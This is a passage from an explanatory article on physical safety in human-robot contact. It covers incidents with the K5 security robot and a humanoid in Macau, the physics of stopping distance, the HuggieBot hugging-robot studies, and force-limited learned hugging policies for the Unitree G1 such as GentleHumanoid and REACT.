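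Knightscope called the collision a "freakish accident" and apologized. It said its K5 robots had covered more than 25,000 miles in 35,000 hours without a reported incident. But a mall security guard had told the parents that a robot hit another child days earlier. That claim is secondhand, but such injuries can easily go unreported. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that its authors know of this kind of shopping mall accident only because the national press covered it.

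### The woman in Macau

At about 9 p.m. on March 5, 2026, a humanoid robot startled a woman in her seventies in the Patane district of northern Macau. She had stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane to check her phone. When she turned around, the robot was behind her and its lights alarmed her, according to Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*.

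The robot belonged to an education center that used it for promotion. A man in his fifties was operating it with a mix of programmed movements and remote control. The center said the robot could avoid obstacles. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) identifies it as a Unitree G1, but The Asia Business Daily's *It Snuck Up Behind an Elderly Woman* says only that it resembled a G1 and that nobody had disclosed the model.

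The robot probably wasn't tracking her. Audacy's *Police detain humanoid robot* describes it as "following close behind her", but the operator told police that the robot was leaving the area, could not get past her quickly and waited. The police also said it had stopped behind her. It may have come up the lane behind her for some distance, since The Asia Business Daily describes a video of it approaching from behind. None of the accounts gives evidence that the operator or the software had chosen her as a target.

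The robot never touched the woman, and she had no injuries, but she felt unwell. She shouted at the robot that it was making her heart race, and it responded by raising both arms. Hospital staff examined and discharged her. The head of the education center said he went with her to the hospital and took her home early the next morning. She did not file a complaint. Footage of two officers leading the robot away prompted online jokes that it had been "arrested", but the police told AFP that they had not seized it, CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) reports.

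### Why a robot needs more room to stop

People often walk about a meter behind a friend without bumping into them. They see the friend slow down, and they can shorten a step or twist a shoulder out of the way. A robot that copies this distance may need more room to stop.

When a person stops, the robot following them keeps moving at speed *v* for its reaction time *t*, while its sensors and software detect the stop. It then brakes with deceleration *a*. The total stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), so doubling the speed doubles the distance traveled before braking and quadruples the braking distance.

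Suppose, for illustration, that a robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and can slow down by 1.5 meters per second each second.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m/s (about 1 mph, the K5's typical speed) | 0.22 m | 0.07 m | 0.29 m |
| 1.2 m/s (an ordinary walk) | 0.60 m | 0.48 m | 1.08 m |
| 2.0 m/s (the G1's top speed, according to IBTimes UK) | 1.00 m | 1.33 m | 2.33 m |

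If a robot is following 1 meter behind a person at an ordinary walking speed and the person stops suddenly, the robot hits them at about 0.5 meters per second. At 2 meters per second, it covers the whole meter before it starts to brake, so it hits them at full speed. A person who reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows twice as hard as the robot would stop from an ordinary walk in 0.6 meters.

Height makes braking harder for a legged robot. To slow down without toppling forward, the robot has to press on the ground in front of its center of mass. In a simple model, its maximum deceleration is gravity times the horizontal distance from the center of mass to that pressure point, divided by the height of the center of mass. With the pressure point 10 centimeters ahead, a robot whose center of mass is 65 centimeters up can slow at about 1.5 meters per second squared, while one whose center of mass is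 a meter up can manage only about 1. The taller robot needs 1.32 meters to stop from an ordinary walk, unless it takes a longer step forward to brake, which also uses up space.

A heavier robot needs more force to slow down at the same rate. With equal braking force and starting speed, a 136-kilogram robot needs almost four times the braking distance of a 35-kilogram one. It would also hit a person with more momentum at the same speed. Designers can fit stronger brakes, but they can't determine a safe following distance from recordings of people walking together.

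This calculation shows why a speed limit would help if robots like the G1 regularly walk behind people. It doesn't explain the collision at the mall, because the K5's stopping distance is short at its usual speed, or the fright in Macau, where the robot stopped without touching anyone. After the Macau incident, the legislators Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng issued a joint statement asking for a speed limit, limits on where humanoids may walk, an emergency stop, compulsory liability insurance and a ban on using robots to frighten the public.

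### Did people get in the way?

Smagin and Knightscope offered much the same defense, that the robot worked properly and a child got in its way. The chess robot may have carried out its program perfectly, but if its design gave it no way to detect a hand, it could injure someone even when working as designed.

The boy's mistake was foreseeable. Chess players often recapture immediately, and a seven-year-old concentrating on the position is unlikely to keep track of whether a robot has finished its move. Universal Robots' *The recent chess robot incident should never have happened* argues that whoever sets up a robot should assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It recommends a soft gripper and sensors that let the arm move only when nobody is near. The argument is sound, although Universal Robots has a commercial interest in it because the company sells arms designed to work near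 people. In chess, the arm could wait until the player's hand has left the board.

Adults make this kind of mistake too. In 2010 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik held out his hand to offer Kosteniuk's robot a draw during a pause, and had to snatch it back when the robot played on. The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022) quotes Smagin as saying the injury was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of play, but Kramnik's near miss had given the robot's operators a warning 12 years earlier.

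The defense is better for the K5 if Knightscope's account is right. A heavy robot that has already turned away and stopped can do little more about a toddler who runs into it, though padding and a guard around the wheels could make the collision less harmful. But toddlers do run up to strange objects, look back at their parents and change direction without warning. Knightscope knew that children came close to its robots, because it cited thousands of encounters with people and pets, including children. If Teng's account is right, the robot failed to stop for a small child on the floor in front of it, which any robot that patrols a mall needs to do.

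*Robot Accident Investigation* borrows the term "moral crumple zones" for cases where human operators take the blame for errors not entirely in their control. The two boys had even less control than an operator, since neither could slow the robot or switch it off.

In Macau, the robot avoided the woman, and the operator's decisions about where to use it and how close to let it get are easier to criticize than the machine. People often stop on the sidewalk to look at their phones, and the operator could have kept the robot farther back or told her it was there before she turned around.

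## HuggieBot, a robot built to hug

The chess robot in Moscow probably could not tell that it was holding a finger. A robot that hugs people closes its arms around someone on purpose, so it needs to detect when to stop squeezing and when to let go. The roboticist Alexis Block worked on this for several years with Katherine Kuchenbecker and other colleagues, first at the University of Pennsylvania and later in Stuttgart and Zürich. They built four versions of a robot called HuggieBot and made many of the changes between versions in response to complaints from people who had hugged it.

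### A padded PR2

HuggieBot 1.0 was a PR2, a two-armed research robot from the company Willow Garage, with a metal body and a large wheeled base. The team covered it in foam and fluffy purple fabric and warmed it with heating pads and the wires from an electric blanket. The robot could not work out a person's size, so an experimenter placed its arms around each participant by hand, and the robot stored the joint angles.

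A stretchable touch sensor detected when the person let go. The team first put it on the robot's chest, but the base stuck out so far that people had to lean over it to make contact. A chest sensor might also have failed when someone most needed it, because a person held too tightly can't pull away from the robot's chest. So the team moved it to the robot's back, where people could press it with their hands.

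Thirty people then hugged the robot 12 times each. The robot was hard and cold in one hug, soft and cold in another, and soft and warm in a third. The other nine hugs combined three levels of tightness with three durations: the robot let go one second after closing its arms, as soon as the person signaled, or five seconds after the signal. People rated the padded robot as safer than the bare one, and they liked the shortest hugs least.

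Summing up the project in a doctoral thesis, *HuggieBot* (2021), Block writes that people dislike being held too long as much as being released too soon. The ratings in this first study support only the dislike of early release, since the overlong hugs scored about as well as the ones that ended on cue. The comments support the dislike of being held too long, because 26 of the 30 people asked during the overlong hugs whether the robot was working or remarked that it wasn't letting go.

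Tightness had no significant effect on the ratings, but the test was weak because the loosest hug didn't touch anyone and the researchers kept the tightest one mild for safety. The study suggests that people like a light squeeze, but it can't show at what pressure a hug becomes too tight.

### Hugging as a kind of grasp

*The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes HuggieBot 2.0, a robot built from scratch that stands 1.75 meters tall on a heavy V-shaped base. The base lets people step in close instead of leaning over, and a counterweight keeps the robot upright even if a large person runs into it. Its two slender, slow-moving Kinova arms are covered in foam and have mittens in place of grippers. Its chest is an inflated plastic vest under heating pads and a sweatshirt.

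A depth camera and person-detection software measure how far away the person is. When the average distance is shrinking and falls below 2.45 meters, the robot asks for a hug and starts closing its arms toward a pose that would fit a small person. Each shoulder and elbow joint stops separately when the torque (twisting force) on it passes a threshold, set at 10 newton-meters for the shoulder and 5 for the elbow. The method comes from a robot hand that closes all its fingers at once and stops each joint when it meets resistance.

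When a joint stops, HuggieBot sets that joint's target to its current angle, so the arm stops pushing inward. Its arms therefore stop earlier around a larger person, whereas a robot that replays a recorded hug keeps its old target and squeezes that person harder.

The thresholds limit torque, so the force on the person also depends on which part of the arm touches them. If the forearm meets someone's back 30 centimeters from the elbow, a torque of 5 newton-meters produces about 17 newtons, the weight of a 1.7-kilogram bag. At 10 centimeters from the elbow, the same torque produces 50 newtons.

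The person can end the hug by taking their hands off the robot's back, which lowers the air pressure in its chest, or by leaning back against its arms. The arms open when the torque on a shoulder or elbow passes 20 newton-meters. That takes a push of about 40 newtons at half a meter from the shoulder.

The team first compared the two robots online by showing 117 people videos of both. Significantly more people said they would rather hug the new one, although their ratings of the robots' friendliness, safety and other qualities did not differ significantly. Later, 77 of these people chose among four photographs, three of HuggieBot 2.0 in different clothes and one of the PR2. They showed no significant preference among the four, which Block and colleagues interpret as a preference of about three to one for the new robot. But people choosing at random would also have picked HuggieBot 2.0 three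 times out of four, so the video comparison is better evidence of a preference for it.

In the laboratory, 32 people then hugged the robot eight times each, once for every combination of three features. The hug began when the camera detected them or when they pressed a key, the arms adjusted to their size or closed by a fixed amount, and the robot let go on their signal or after a set time. Only the adjustment to size made a significant difference. It made the hugs seem more natural and enjoyable, and the robot seem friendlier and more intelligent. People rated the robot as very safe in every condition.

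Letting go when the person signaled did not significantly improve the ratings, though 17 people said they preferred it. The timed hugs used for comparison were too short, ending one second after the arms closed. The experiment did not test how people would react to a robot that held on after they wanted to leave.

### Hands in the wrong place

HuggieBot 2.0 raised its arms to the same height for everyone. It hugged tall people too low and short people too high, and seven of the 32 participants complained that its hands had ended up near their neck or on their buttocks. Block, Seifi and colleagues (2022), in *In the Arms of a Robot*, describe how HuggieBot 3.0 estimates a person's height *H* in meters from the camera image:

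*H* = (*D* × *b* / *f*) − (0.5518 × *D*) + 1.73

Here *D* is the distance to the person in meters, *b* is the height in pixels of the box the software draws around them, and *f* is the camera's focal length, 651.55 pixels. The first term converts the height of the box into meters. The camera sits 1.73 meters above the floor and can't see the person's lower legs, so the other two terms give the height of the lowest point it can see. For someone 2.5 meters away, that point is about 0.35 meters above the floor. A box 350 pixels tall adds 1.34 meters, so the person's estimated height is 1.69 meters.

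An error of 10 pixels changes the robot's height estimate by about 4 centimeters, so it averages five estimates. It then chooses how high to lift its arms by interpolating between two settings the researchers had found by hand, for people 1.40 and 1.93 meters tall. In a test with 16 new people, the average rating for hand placement was 8.4 out of 10. The lowest rating, a 4, came from a man 1.83 meters tall who tended not to stand up straight, so the robot underestimated his height.

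The team also changed how the robot starts a hug. HuggieBot 2.0 began closing its slow arms only after people had started walking toward it, so they often had to stand and wait. The new version first opens its arms and asks for a hug, then closes its arms once the person walks forward.

Some thin people had barely felt the old robot's arms, so the researchers set a closing target too small for anyone to fit inside. This is safe only because the torque limits stop the arms before they reach it. Stray high torque readings had sometimes stopped a joint too early, so the robot now averages three readings to decide when to stop closing. It still opens its arms after a single high reading, because ending a hug by mistake does little harm.

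Better contact created new problems. The edge of the robot's wrist pressed uncomfortably into some people's backs. A torque sensor can't detect this because it gives the same reading whether a force is spread over a wide area or concentrated on a narrow edge. The researchers turned the wrists so that the flat side touched the person. The squeeze was now too tight for many people, so they reduced the elbow movement from 5 degrees to 3.

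They also made it easier to leave while the robot was patting, rubbing or squeezing. The release threshold during these gestures had been 60 newton-meters, to keep people from triggering a release by accident, but test users complained about how hard they had to lean back. The team lowered it to 40 and kept the threshold for an ordinary embrace at 20. HuggieBot 3.0's software still does not respond to a person's attempts to leave during a squeeze of fixed length, which lasts about two seconds.

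### What the inflated chest can feel

A pressure sensor and a microphone in the back half of the robot's chest take about 45 readings per second. Block and colleagues report that HuggieBot 2.0 detects the start of a hug at 50 kilopascals above the resting pressure and the end at 10 kilopascals above it. The unit is probably a mistake, since 50 kilopascals is about half of atmospheric pressure.

Measurements of children's hugs also suggest that number is too high. In *Study of Children's Hugging for Interactive Robot Design*, Kim, Alspach and colleagues at Disney Research in Pittsburgh asked 28 children aged 4 to 10 to give a plush doll three soft hugs and three strong ones. An air bladder inside the doll recorded the pressure. One child's data were lost, leaving 162 hugs. The highest pressure was 2.623 psi, or about 18 kilopascals, including the 1.4 to 2 kilopascals already in the bladder.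 Most soft hugs stayed below 7 kilopascals, and most strong ones exceeded it.

These figures are for air pressure inside one doll, and the same hug would give different figures with a larger or softer bladder. The researchers took the measurements to learn how much hugging a toy robot must withstand. They did not measure the pressure on anyone's skin, so 18 kilopascals is not a safe limit for a robot hugging a child. HuggieBot's designers also had to deal with strong hugs, because some adults squeezed version 2.0 hard enough to pop holes in its chest.

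In HuggieBot 3.0, the chest also detects what the person's hands are doing. A squeeze raises the air pressure sharply. Pats and rubs change the pressure in similar ways, but a pat is much louder. A program trained on recordings of the 32 earlier participants uses about one second of data to classify each movement as a hold, rub, pat or squeeze. It was right 88 percent of the time on recordings it had not seen, but it did not work well enough on HuggieBot 3.0's new chest. The researchers retrained it on recordings of ten of those participants and five other people hugging the new chest. The retrained program was right 86 percent of the time with the 16 people who tested HuggieBot 3.0, but only 53.5 percent of the time with one of them. People often paused between movements, so Block and colleagues also counted "hold" as correct whatever gesture they had asked for, which makes the 86 percent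 figure generous.

The robot then picks a response at random, favoring those that earlier participants had rated highly. It answers a squeeze with a squeeze 81 percent of the time. If the person stays still for 1.5 seconds, it may squeeze, rub or pat them. Mistaking a pat for a rub does little harm, but failing to notice that someone wants to leave is much more serious.

Light hugs make that mistake more likely. If a person hardly presses on the robot's back, the pressure barely changes when they let go. The Disney researchers had a similar problem with one child, who hugged so softly that they needed the video to tell when each hug began and ended. At another laboratory, a person gave a robot an "air hug" without touching it. The robot did not detect when to let go, and an experimenter had to free the person. Some of HuggieBot's users had panicked when it didn't release them at once.

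If the chest pressure has not risen by the time its arms close, HuggieBot 4.0 holds the person for about three seconds and then lets go without waiting for a signal. It also watches the person as its arms close and reopens them if the person stops or backs away.

Block removed the robot's pats and rubs from HuggieBot 4.0 because they sometimes made its arms jerk. The manufacturer's engineers could not explain or predict the jerks. The 2022 paper calls them small and says they never hurt anyone, while the thesis calls them "random and forceful". The robot still recognizes a user's pats and rubs, but it responds only with squeezes.

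### Hugs after a stressful speech

The last study tested whether a robot's hug helps people recover from stress. Block recruited 57 people and excluded five for not following instructions or for inappropriate behavior. The other 52 each gave a five-minute speech about why they deserved their dream job, then spent five minutes counting down from 1,022 in steps of 13. A panel of three supposed experts watched, and one of them sounded a buzzer at every mistake.

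Each person then spent ten minutes in one of five conditions. One group could hug an actress who behaved naturally, and another hugged the same actress while she moved like the robot and avoided eye contact. A third group hugged HuggieBot, and a fourth hugged a passive version whose arms never touched them. The last group had nobody to hug. About 35 minutes after the stressful tasks, everyone could hug the active robot. The researchers tracked heart rate throughout and took up to seven saliva samples to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, and oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding.

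Block concludes that HuggieBot can have positive physiological effects and is "somewhat comparable to hugging a person". An overview by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems leaves out the "somewhat", but the more cautious wording fits the study's design better. With only about ten people in each group, the study could easily miss a real difference between the robot and the actress. The actress was also a stranger, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the robot compares with a friend. Everyone hugged the robot in the second round, so that round had no group without a hug for comparison.

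### Where the safety came from

The project produced 11 guidelines for hugging robots, about half of which concern safety. The robot should be soft, adjust its embrace to the person's size and position, and put its arms at the right height. It should let go reliably when the person wants to leave, wherever their arms are. It should also wait for the person to walk toward it before closing its arms. A robot that followed this last rule would probably not have hugged the student in Xi'an, because the robot approached her, according to news accounts.

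None of the guidelines sets a maximum force or pressure. One recommends occasional unprompted gestures, which can conflict with the rule about letting go. With HuggieBot 3.0, the person could not make the robot release them at certain moments, including during an unprompted squeeze.

HuggieBot measures the torque in its arms as they close, so it doesn't need to predict exactly how hard they will press. Its hardware also limits the harm a mistake can do. The arms close at around 20 centimeters per second, and a person can overpower them. Nobody was hurt when the software failed to prevent the arms from jerking unexpectedly.

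HuggieBot's heavy base can't walk into anyone or fall on them, and it lets people lean back against the robot's arms to get out of a hug. Someone who leaned back like that against a walking humanoid might pull it off balance, and the humanoid could mistake its own balancing movements for a person trying to leave.

The participants were adults who had volunteered to hug a robot, and they practiced or watched a demonstration first, with an experimenter nearby. A child who runs up to a robot in a shopping mall has had no such preparation. HuggieBot 2.0 gave more than 850 hugs in its laboratory study, sometimes 200 in a day. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the true injury rate could be as high as about one in 280 hugs (the upper 95 percent confidence limit), or an injury every day or two at 200 hugs a day.

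## Humanoids that learn to hug from recordings of people

HuggieBot stops each arm joint when the joint meets resistance. Humanoids that learn from recordings of people tend to push harder instead, because their training rewards them for returning to the recorded pose.

### Why imitation makes a robot stiff

Engineers usually use reinforcement learning to train a motion-tracking policy on retargeted recordings. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot try movements, and a program scores each attempt, largely by how closely the robot follows the reference movement.

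A common scoring term is exp(−*e*/*σ*²), where *e* is the average squared distance between the robot's body parts and their reference positions, and *σ* sets how strict the score is. Shibata and colleagues use *σ* = 0.3 meters for body positions in REACT, their system for hugs and other gestures. A robot exactly on the reference scores 1. If every body part is 10 centimeters off, it scores about 0.89, and at 30 centimeters about 0.37. A position error of a given size lowers the score equally whether the robot has stumbled or its hand has stopped against someone's ribs, so the policy learns to correct both.

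A replayed hug squeezes a broader person harder, and a learned policy can make this worse. The policy sends new target angles to the joints 50 times a second. When someone's body stops the arm short, the policy can move the targets deeper into the person until the arm catches up or the motors reach their limits. Weaker springs in the joints don't reliably prevent this, because the policy can compensate by setting more distant targets. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a robot's softness depends mainly on what its training rewards.

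The researchers measured stiffness by pushing on the hands of a standing G1 in simulation and dividing the force by the distance the hands moved. A policy that had learned only to track had a stiffness of about 550 newtons per meter, so it would take about 28 newtons to hold a hand 5 centimeters from its target. The arms themselves were probably stiffer, because the robot tended to shuffle its feet, which added to the distance the hands moved.

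Random pushes during training don't necessarily soften a robot. In Margolis and colleagues' test, the stiff policy had experienced the same pushes as the compliant one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantBot*, found that pulls during training can even make a robot stiffer. They pulled on simulated G1s with a steady 5 or 10 newtons. The pulled body part moved 10.0 centimeters on average on a robot with no such training, but only 6.8 centimeters on one that had practiced with pulls. The reward still favored the reference pose, so the second robot had learned to resist the pulls.

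A stiff robot can also throw itself off balance. In *Compliant GMT*, Parsuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) made simulated G1s dance right next to a rigid wall. With one standard tracker, the robot shoved itself away from the wall and recovered. With another, it hit the wall so hard that the impact threw it back, and a person in the wall's place would have taken that blow.

### GentleHumanoid's spring and force cap

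*GentleHumanoid*, by Lu, Feng and colleagues at Stanford (2025), changes which movement earns the reward. The training software calculates how a soft arm would move if someone pushed on it, and rewards the robot for moving that way.

The calculation follows six points on the upper body: the shoulders, elbows and hands. Each behaves like a small mass of 0.1 kilograms with two forces acting on it, a driving force and an interaction force. The driving force pulls the point toward the recorded movement:

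*f*drive = *K*p(*x*target − *x*) + *K*d(*v*target − *v*)

Here *x* is the point's position and *v* is its velocity. The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper, set so that the point returns to its target quickly without swinging past it.

The interaction force represents contact with a person or object. Physics simulators can calculate contact forces, but these are often noisy and arise only when the simulated robot happens to bump into something. Lu and colleagues therefore attach a virtual spring to the arm. To simulate the robot pressing against someone (resistive contact), they fix the far end of the spring where the contact began, so the spring resists as the arm moves on. To simulate someone moving the robot's arm (guiding contact), they set the far end at a posture taken from recordings of people. Because the posture covers the whole arm, the forces on the shoulder,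 elbow and hand are consistent with one another, as they would be if a person moved the arm.

No outside force acts on the simulated robot 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the springs act on one arm, both arms or a single point, and their stiffness varies fiftyfold. The variety matters because the policy has to handle contacts that no one recorded.

A spring alone would still pull too hard if the robot badly misjudged someone's size, so a cap scales the driving force down:

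*f*capped = min(1, *τ*/|*f*drive|) × *f*drive

The limit *τ* varies randomly between 5 and 15 newtons during training, and an operator can set it when the robot is in use. Lu and colleagues set the spring's stiffness to *τ* divided by 0.05 meters, so a limit of 10 newtons gives a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter.

Suppose the robot's hand rests against someone's back, 8 centimeters short of its target. The spring would pull with 200 × 0.08 = 16 newtons. This exceeds the 10-newton limit, so the formula multiplies the force by 10/16 to bring it down to 10 newtons. The table compares the forces at other distances with those of the stiff tracker that Margolis and colleagues measured, assuming that the tracker's stiffness stays the same and its motors are strong enough.

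| Distance short of the target | Spring before the cap | Scaling factor | Force after the cap | Stiff tracker (550 N/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 4 N | 1 | 4 N | 11 N |
| 5 cm | 10 N | 1 | 10 N | 28 N |
| 8 cm | 16 N | 0.625 | 10 N | 44 N |
| 20 cm | 40 N | 0.25 | 10 N | 110 N |

The cap takes effect at 5 centimeters whatever the limit. Lowering the limit therefore softens light contact as well as hard contact.

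Other laboratories have made the stiffness adjustable without this kind of cap. For SoftMimic, Margolis and colleagues calculate in advance how the whole body should give way under many forces, then reward the policy for reproducing those movements. *CHIP* (2025) changes the goals that the policy receives during training and keeps the rewarded movement the same. A very soft spring can also be gentle, but its pull grows with distance.

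GentleHumanoid's force limit applies to the calculated arm, and the real motors can exceed it because training only rewards the policy for matching the calculation more closely. A separate penalty for excessive force begins 10 newtons above the limit, so with a 10-newton limit it begins at 20 newtons. The limit also applies to each point separately, so if both hands pull on someone's back with 10 newtons each, they press the person against the robot's chest with 20.

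The robot has no touch sensors on its arms. Its policy receives recent joint positions and its own recent commands, and if an arm isn't where the commands should have put it, something is probably holding it. A forward model also compares expected and actual movement, but here the network learns to do this without an explicit prediction step. Force estimates of this kind are rough. The network that Margolis and colleagues trained to estimate outside forces for their own system had an average noise of 4 newtons, which is most of GentleHumanoid's lowest force limit.

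### Tests with a force gauge, a mannequin and a balloon

Lu and colleagues used a handheld force gauge to measure the force needed at the wrist to move a real G1's arm. With an ordinary tracking policy, the force peaked at 24.59 newtons. With a policy trained against pushes of up to 30 newtons on the hands, it peaked at 51.14, which fits the finding that practice with pushes can teach a robot to resist. With either policy, the robot tended to shift its torso instead of letting the arm move, and often became unbalanced. With GentleHumanoid set to 10 newtons, moving the arm took about 10 newtons in different postures, and the robot kept its balance.

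In simulation, the researchers also pulled the robot out of a hugging pose, as someone trying to break free might. The force at GentleHumanoid's hand settled at around 10 newtons, compared with more than 13 for the policy trained against pushes and more than 20 for the ordinary tracker. At the elbow and shoulder, the force stayed between about 7 and 10 newtons, compared with 15 to 20 at the highest for the other two.

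By these figures, GentleHumanoid's arms are easier to push away than HuggieBot's, which open after a push of about 40 newtons at half a meter from the shoulder and then stay open. GentleHumanoid's arms give way while the person pushes, but would presumably close again if the person stopped before the recorded hug ended.

To test the hug, the researchers put pressure-sensing pads around a mannequin's waist. The G1 hugged the mannequin once with the two lined up and once with the mannequin deliberately out of place. GentleHumanoid's forces stayed moderate and steady in both positions. The other policies pressed hard on small areas, produced forces that rose or fluctuated, or failed to maintain the hug. The misaligned hug is the more useful test because people outside a laboratory rarely stand exactly where the recorded hug requires.

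But a mannequin doesn't breathe, flinch or step back. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated springs also leave out friction and how living tissue gives under pressure.

With a force limit of 5 newtons, the G1 robot held a balloon without damaging it. Under the other two policies, the robot squeezed the balloon until it lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

On the real robot, the force sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulation and the real world, and think more precise control may require touch sensors. An extra 3 newtons is small compared with the force of an ordinary hug, but it is 60 percent of the lowest setting, 5 newtons. The researchers based the range of 5 to 15 newtons partly on the pressures in children's hugs and kept it well below the pain limits in a safety specification for robots.

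The G1 also hugged people of various heights and builds. Each person wore a hat with motion-capture markers so that a tracking system in the room could measure their position and height. Software estimated their body shape from a picture from the robot's head camera, then adjusted the recorded hug so that the robot's hands would reach the back of their waist. The robot walked to within 10 centimeters of the person before switching to the hugging policy. Lu and colleagues describe the hugs as comfortable but report no ratings or force measurements from the people.

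### Less favorable results from other laboratories

Li and colleagues tested the released GentleHumanoid policy in simulation. Under steady pulls, it yielded 13.4 centimeters, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary tracker and 18.8 for their own CompliantBot. When a soft spring with a fixed anchor pulled on the robot, the average force on GentleHumanoid was 6.89 newtons, barely below the ordinary tracker's 7.04. This test is somewhat unfair to GentleHumanoid because it included pulls on the knees and ankles, and GentleHumanoid learns to yield only in its upper body.

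The results for balance are more worrying. Parsuram and colleagues had several policies follow recorded movements with nobody touching the robot. GentleHumanoid stayed upright in 68.6 percent of the walking segments and 46.2 percent of the more dynamic ones, compared with 98.9 and 90.4 percent for SONIC, a standard tracker. Lu and colleagues had removed some highly dynamic movements from GentleHumanoid's training, which may partly explain its result on the dynamic segments but probably not its result on walking, an ordinary movement.

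Parsuram and colleagues also pushed down on the robot's hand with steadily increasing force. With two policies that yield with the whole body, the robot bent its knees and squatted. It kept its legs straight and eventually fell when running GentleHumanoid. A person who feels faint and hangs on to the robot's arm would exert a similar downward force.

Both teams compared GentleHumanoid with their own systems, so they had a reason to choose tests that suited those systems. Still, the results show that soft arms don't make the whole robot safe to lean on.

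### Retargeting that keeps the hands on the partner

GentleHumanoid needs the hat and the waist measurements partly because ordinary retargeting does not preserve where the hugger touches the partner. A G1 is about 1.3 meters tall. If software shrinks the movements of a 1.75-meter person to fit it, a hand that rested on the partner's back 1.2 meters above the floor drops to about 0.9 meters. The reach around the partner also shrinks by a quarter, while the partner stays the same size.

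Shibata and colleagues measured how many contacts are lost in retargeting. They marked the real contacts by hand in 80 recordings of two people hugging, shaking hands, high-fiving, linking arms or patting each other on the back. They then retargeted the recordings with General Motion Retargeting (GMR), a tool that fits the robot to one person's pose without accounting for whom that person is touching. Only 0.42 percent of the contacts ended up within 10 centimeters of the right place, and none of those in the hugs did. GentleHumanoid's training recordings were also retargeted with GMR, although its hugging software later aims the hands at each person's waist.

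Huang and colleagues preserve the distances between the two bodies and also let the human partner's arms move slightly to meet the robot's. Their method recovered 68 percent of contacts at a tolerance of 20 centimeters, compared with 60 percent for a standard method that matches joint positions. A policy trained on the resulting motions must decide when to move as well as where, because a robot that has learned only an average handshake may hold out its hand too early or too late. A real G1 performed their hug, handshake and high-five in response to a text command.

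*HumiMimic* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 1,200 internet videos of pairs of people, totaling about 4.6 hours. About a fifth show social exchanges and 13 percent show sparring. The software gives more weight to body parts that are close together or important to the interaction, then adjusts the robot's movements to account for balance and collisions. Internet video could supply far more recordings of hugs than any motion-capture studio, but it still wouldn't capture the forces involved.

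REACT, which Shibata and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon and Keio, first identifies which contacts matter. Software flags every place where one person's arm comes within 15 centimeters of the other person. This produces many false contacts, since arms pass close to heads and elbows on their way into a hug. A vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text, then uses views of the two bodies from three angles and a description of the gesture to label each candidate as essential, incidental, unnecessary or one to avoid. In a hug, palms on the back are essential, while a hand on the head is one to avoid. REACT keeps only the essential and incidental contacts.

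The retargeting software matches each point on the human body's surface to a point on the robot's. It then adjusts the robot and the partner in turn, pulling the labeled points together. Body parts that came close without touching keep their original distance, and a penalty discourages overlap between the bodies.

This method preserved 59.4 percent of the hand-marked contacts to within 10 centimeters and 92.0 percent to within 20, while GMR preserved only 1.3 percent to within 20. The vision-language model contributed little to this result, because the method preserved 58.0 percent to within 10 centimeters without it. The model helped mainly by removing false contacts.

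The labels were least accurate for hugs, where they captured only about 20 percent of the hand-marked contacts and only about 8 percent of the labels were correct. One reason is that the software checks only for contacts made by a hand, forearm or upper arm. This makes it miss a chest pressed against a chest, although a third of the marked hug contacts began at someone's torso or pelvis.

### REACT's reward for touching with the right force

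REACT first trains a teacher policy in simulation and gives it the partner's exact position and movements. The teacher receives rewards for bringing the labeled points together, approaching them from the correct side and pressing with a force between 5 and 50 newtons.

Any force inside this band earns the full force reward of 1 for that contact. Below the band, the reward is exp(−0.5 × (5 − *F*)), where *F* is the force in newtons. Above it, the reward is exp(−0.05 × (*F* − 50)). A touch of 3 newtons, which is 2 newtons too light, therefore earns about 0.37, the same as a push of 70 newtons, which is 20 newtons too hard.

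This probably helps the robot learn to make contact, but gives it little incentive to be gentle. A 49-newton push gets the same reward as a 6-newton touch, and the top of the rewarded band is more than three times GentleHumanoid's highest limit. In the total score, the force reward has a weight of 0.5 for each contact, while the reward for bringing the labeled points together has a weight of 5, averaged over the contacts. The force reward covers only the robot's wrists, elbows and shoulders. It affects forces at the chest indirectly, since arms that pull less hard also press the person less hard against the chest.

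The simulated partner follows a recorded human movement. The robot can push it, and it pushes back, but it doesn't flinch, complain or decide to leave. The teacher therefore never trains with someone who wants the hug to stop.

### Hugging from the robot's own camera

A real robot can't look up its partner's exact position. Shibata and colleagues therefore train a second policy, the student, to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's own body sensors and depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance. The student receives five images covering the last two seconds. During training it also predicts how the partner will move next, which encourages it to keep track of a person who is partly out of view.

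The G1's camera normally points about 48 degrees downward, so the researchers built a level mount. The camera's own depth readings lost the partner's outline whenever the robot moved, so on the real robot they used software to estimate depth from the color image instead.

On recordings it had not trained on, the student for hugs made 34.5 percent of the labeled contacts at a tolerance of 30 centimeters. The figure was 82.0 percent for handshakes, 67.8 for linking arms, 51.1 for pats on the back and 13.1 for high-fives. A hug in roughly the right shape can still score badly, because the hands may rest on the wrong part of the back or arrive late. But 30 centimeters is a generous tolerance, and could be the distance between someone's waist and the back of their neck.

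Predicting the partner's future movement helped with most gestures but not with hugs, where contact rose to 43.2 percent without it. Contact fell to 20.4 percent when the robot didn't predict the partner at all. The limited view explains some of the missed contacts. On the hugs used to train the student, the teacher made 80.2 percent of the contacts and the student made 49.9 percent.

Using separate software to estimate the partner's pose from the camera worked much worse than using depth images directly, because the partner blocks the view at hugging distance. In an earlier version of the system, a policy that relied on such software made 5.7 percent of hug contacts, compared with 38.0 percent for the one that used depth images.

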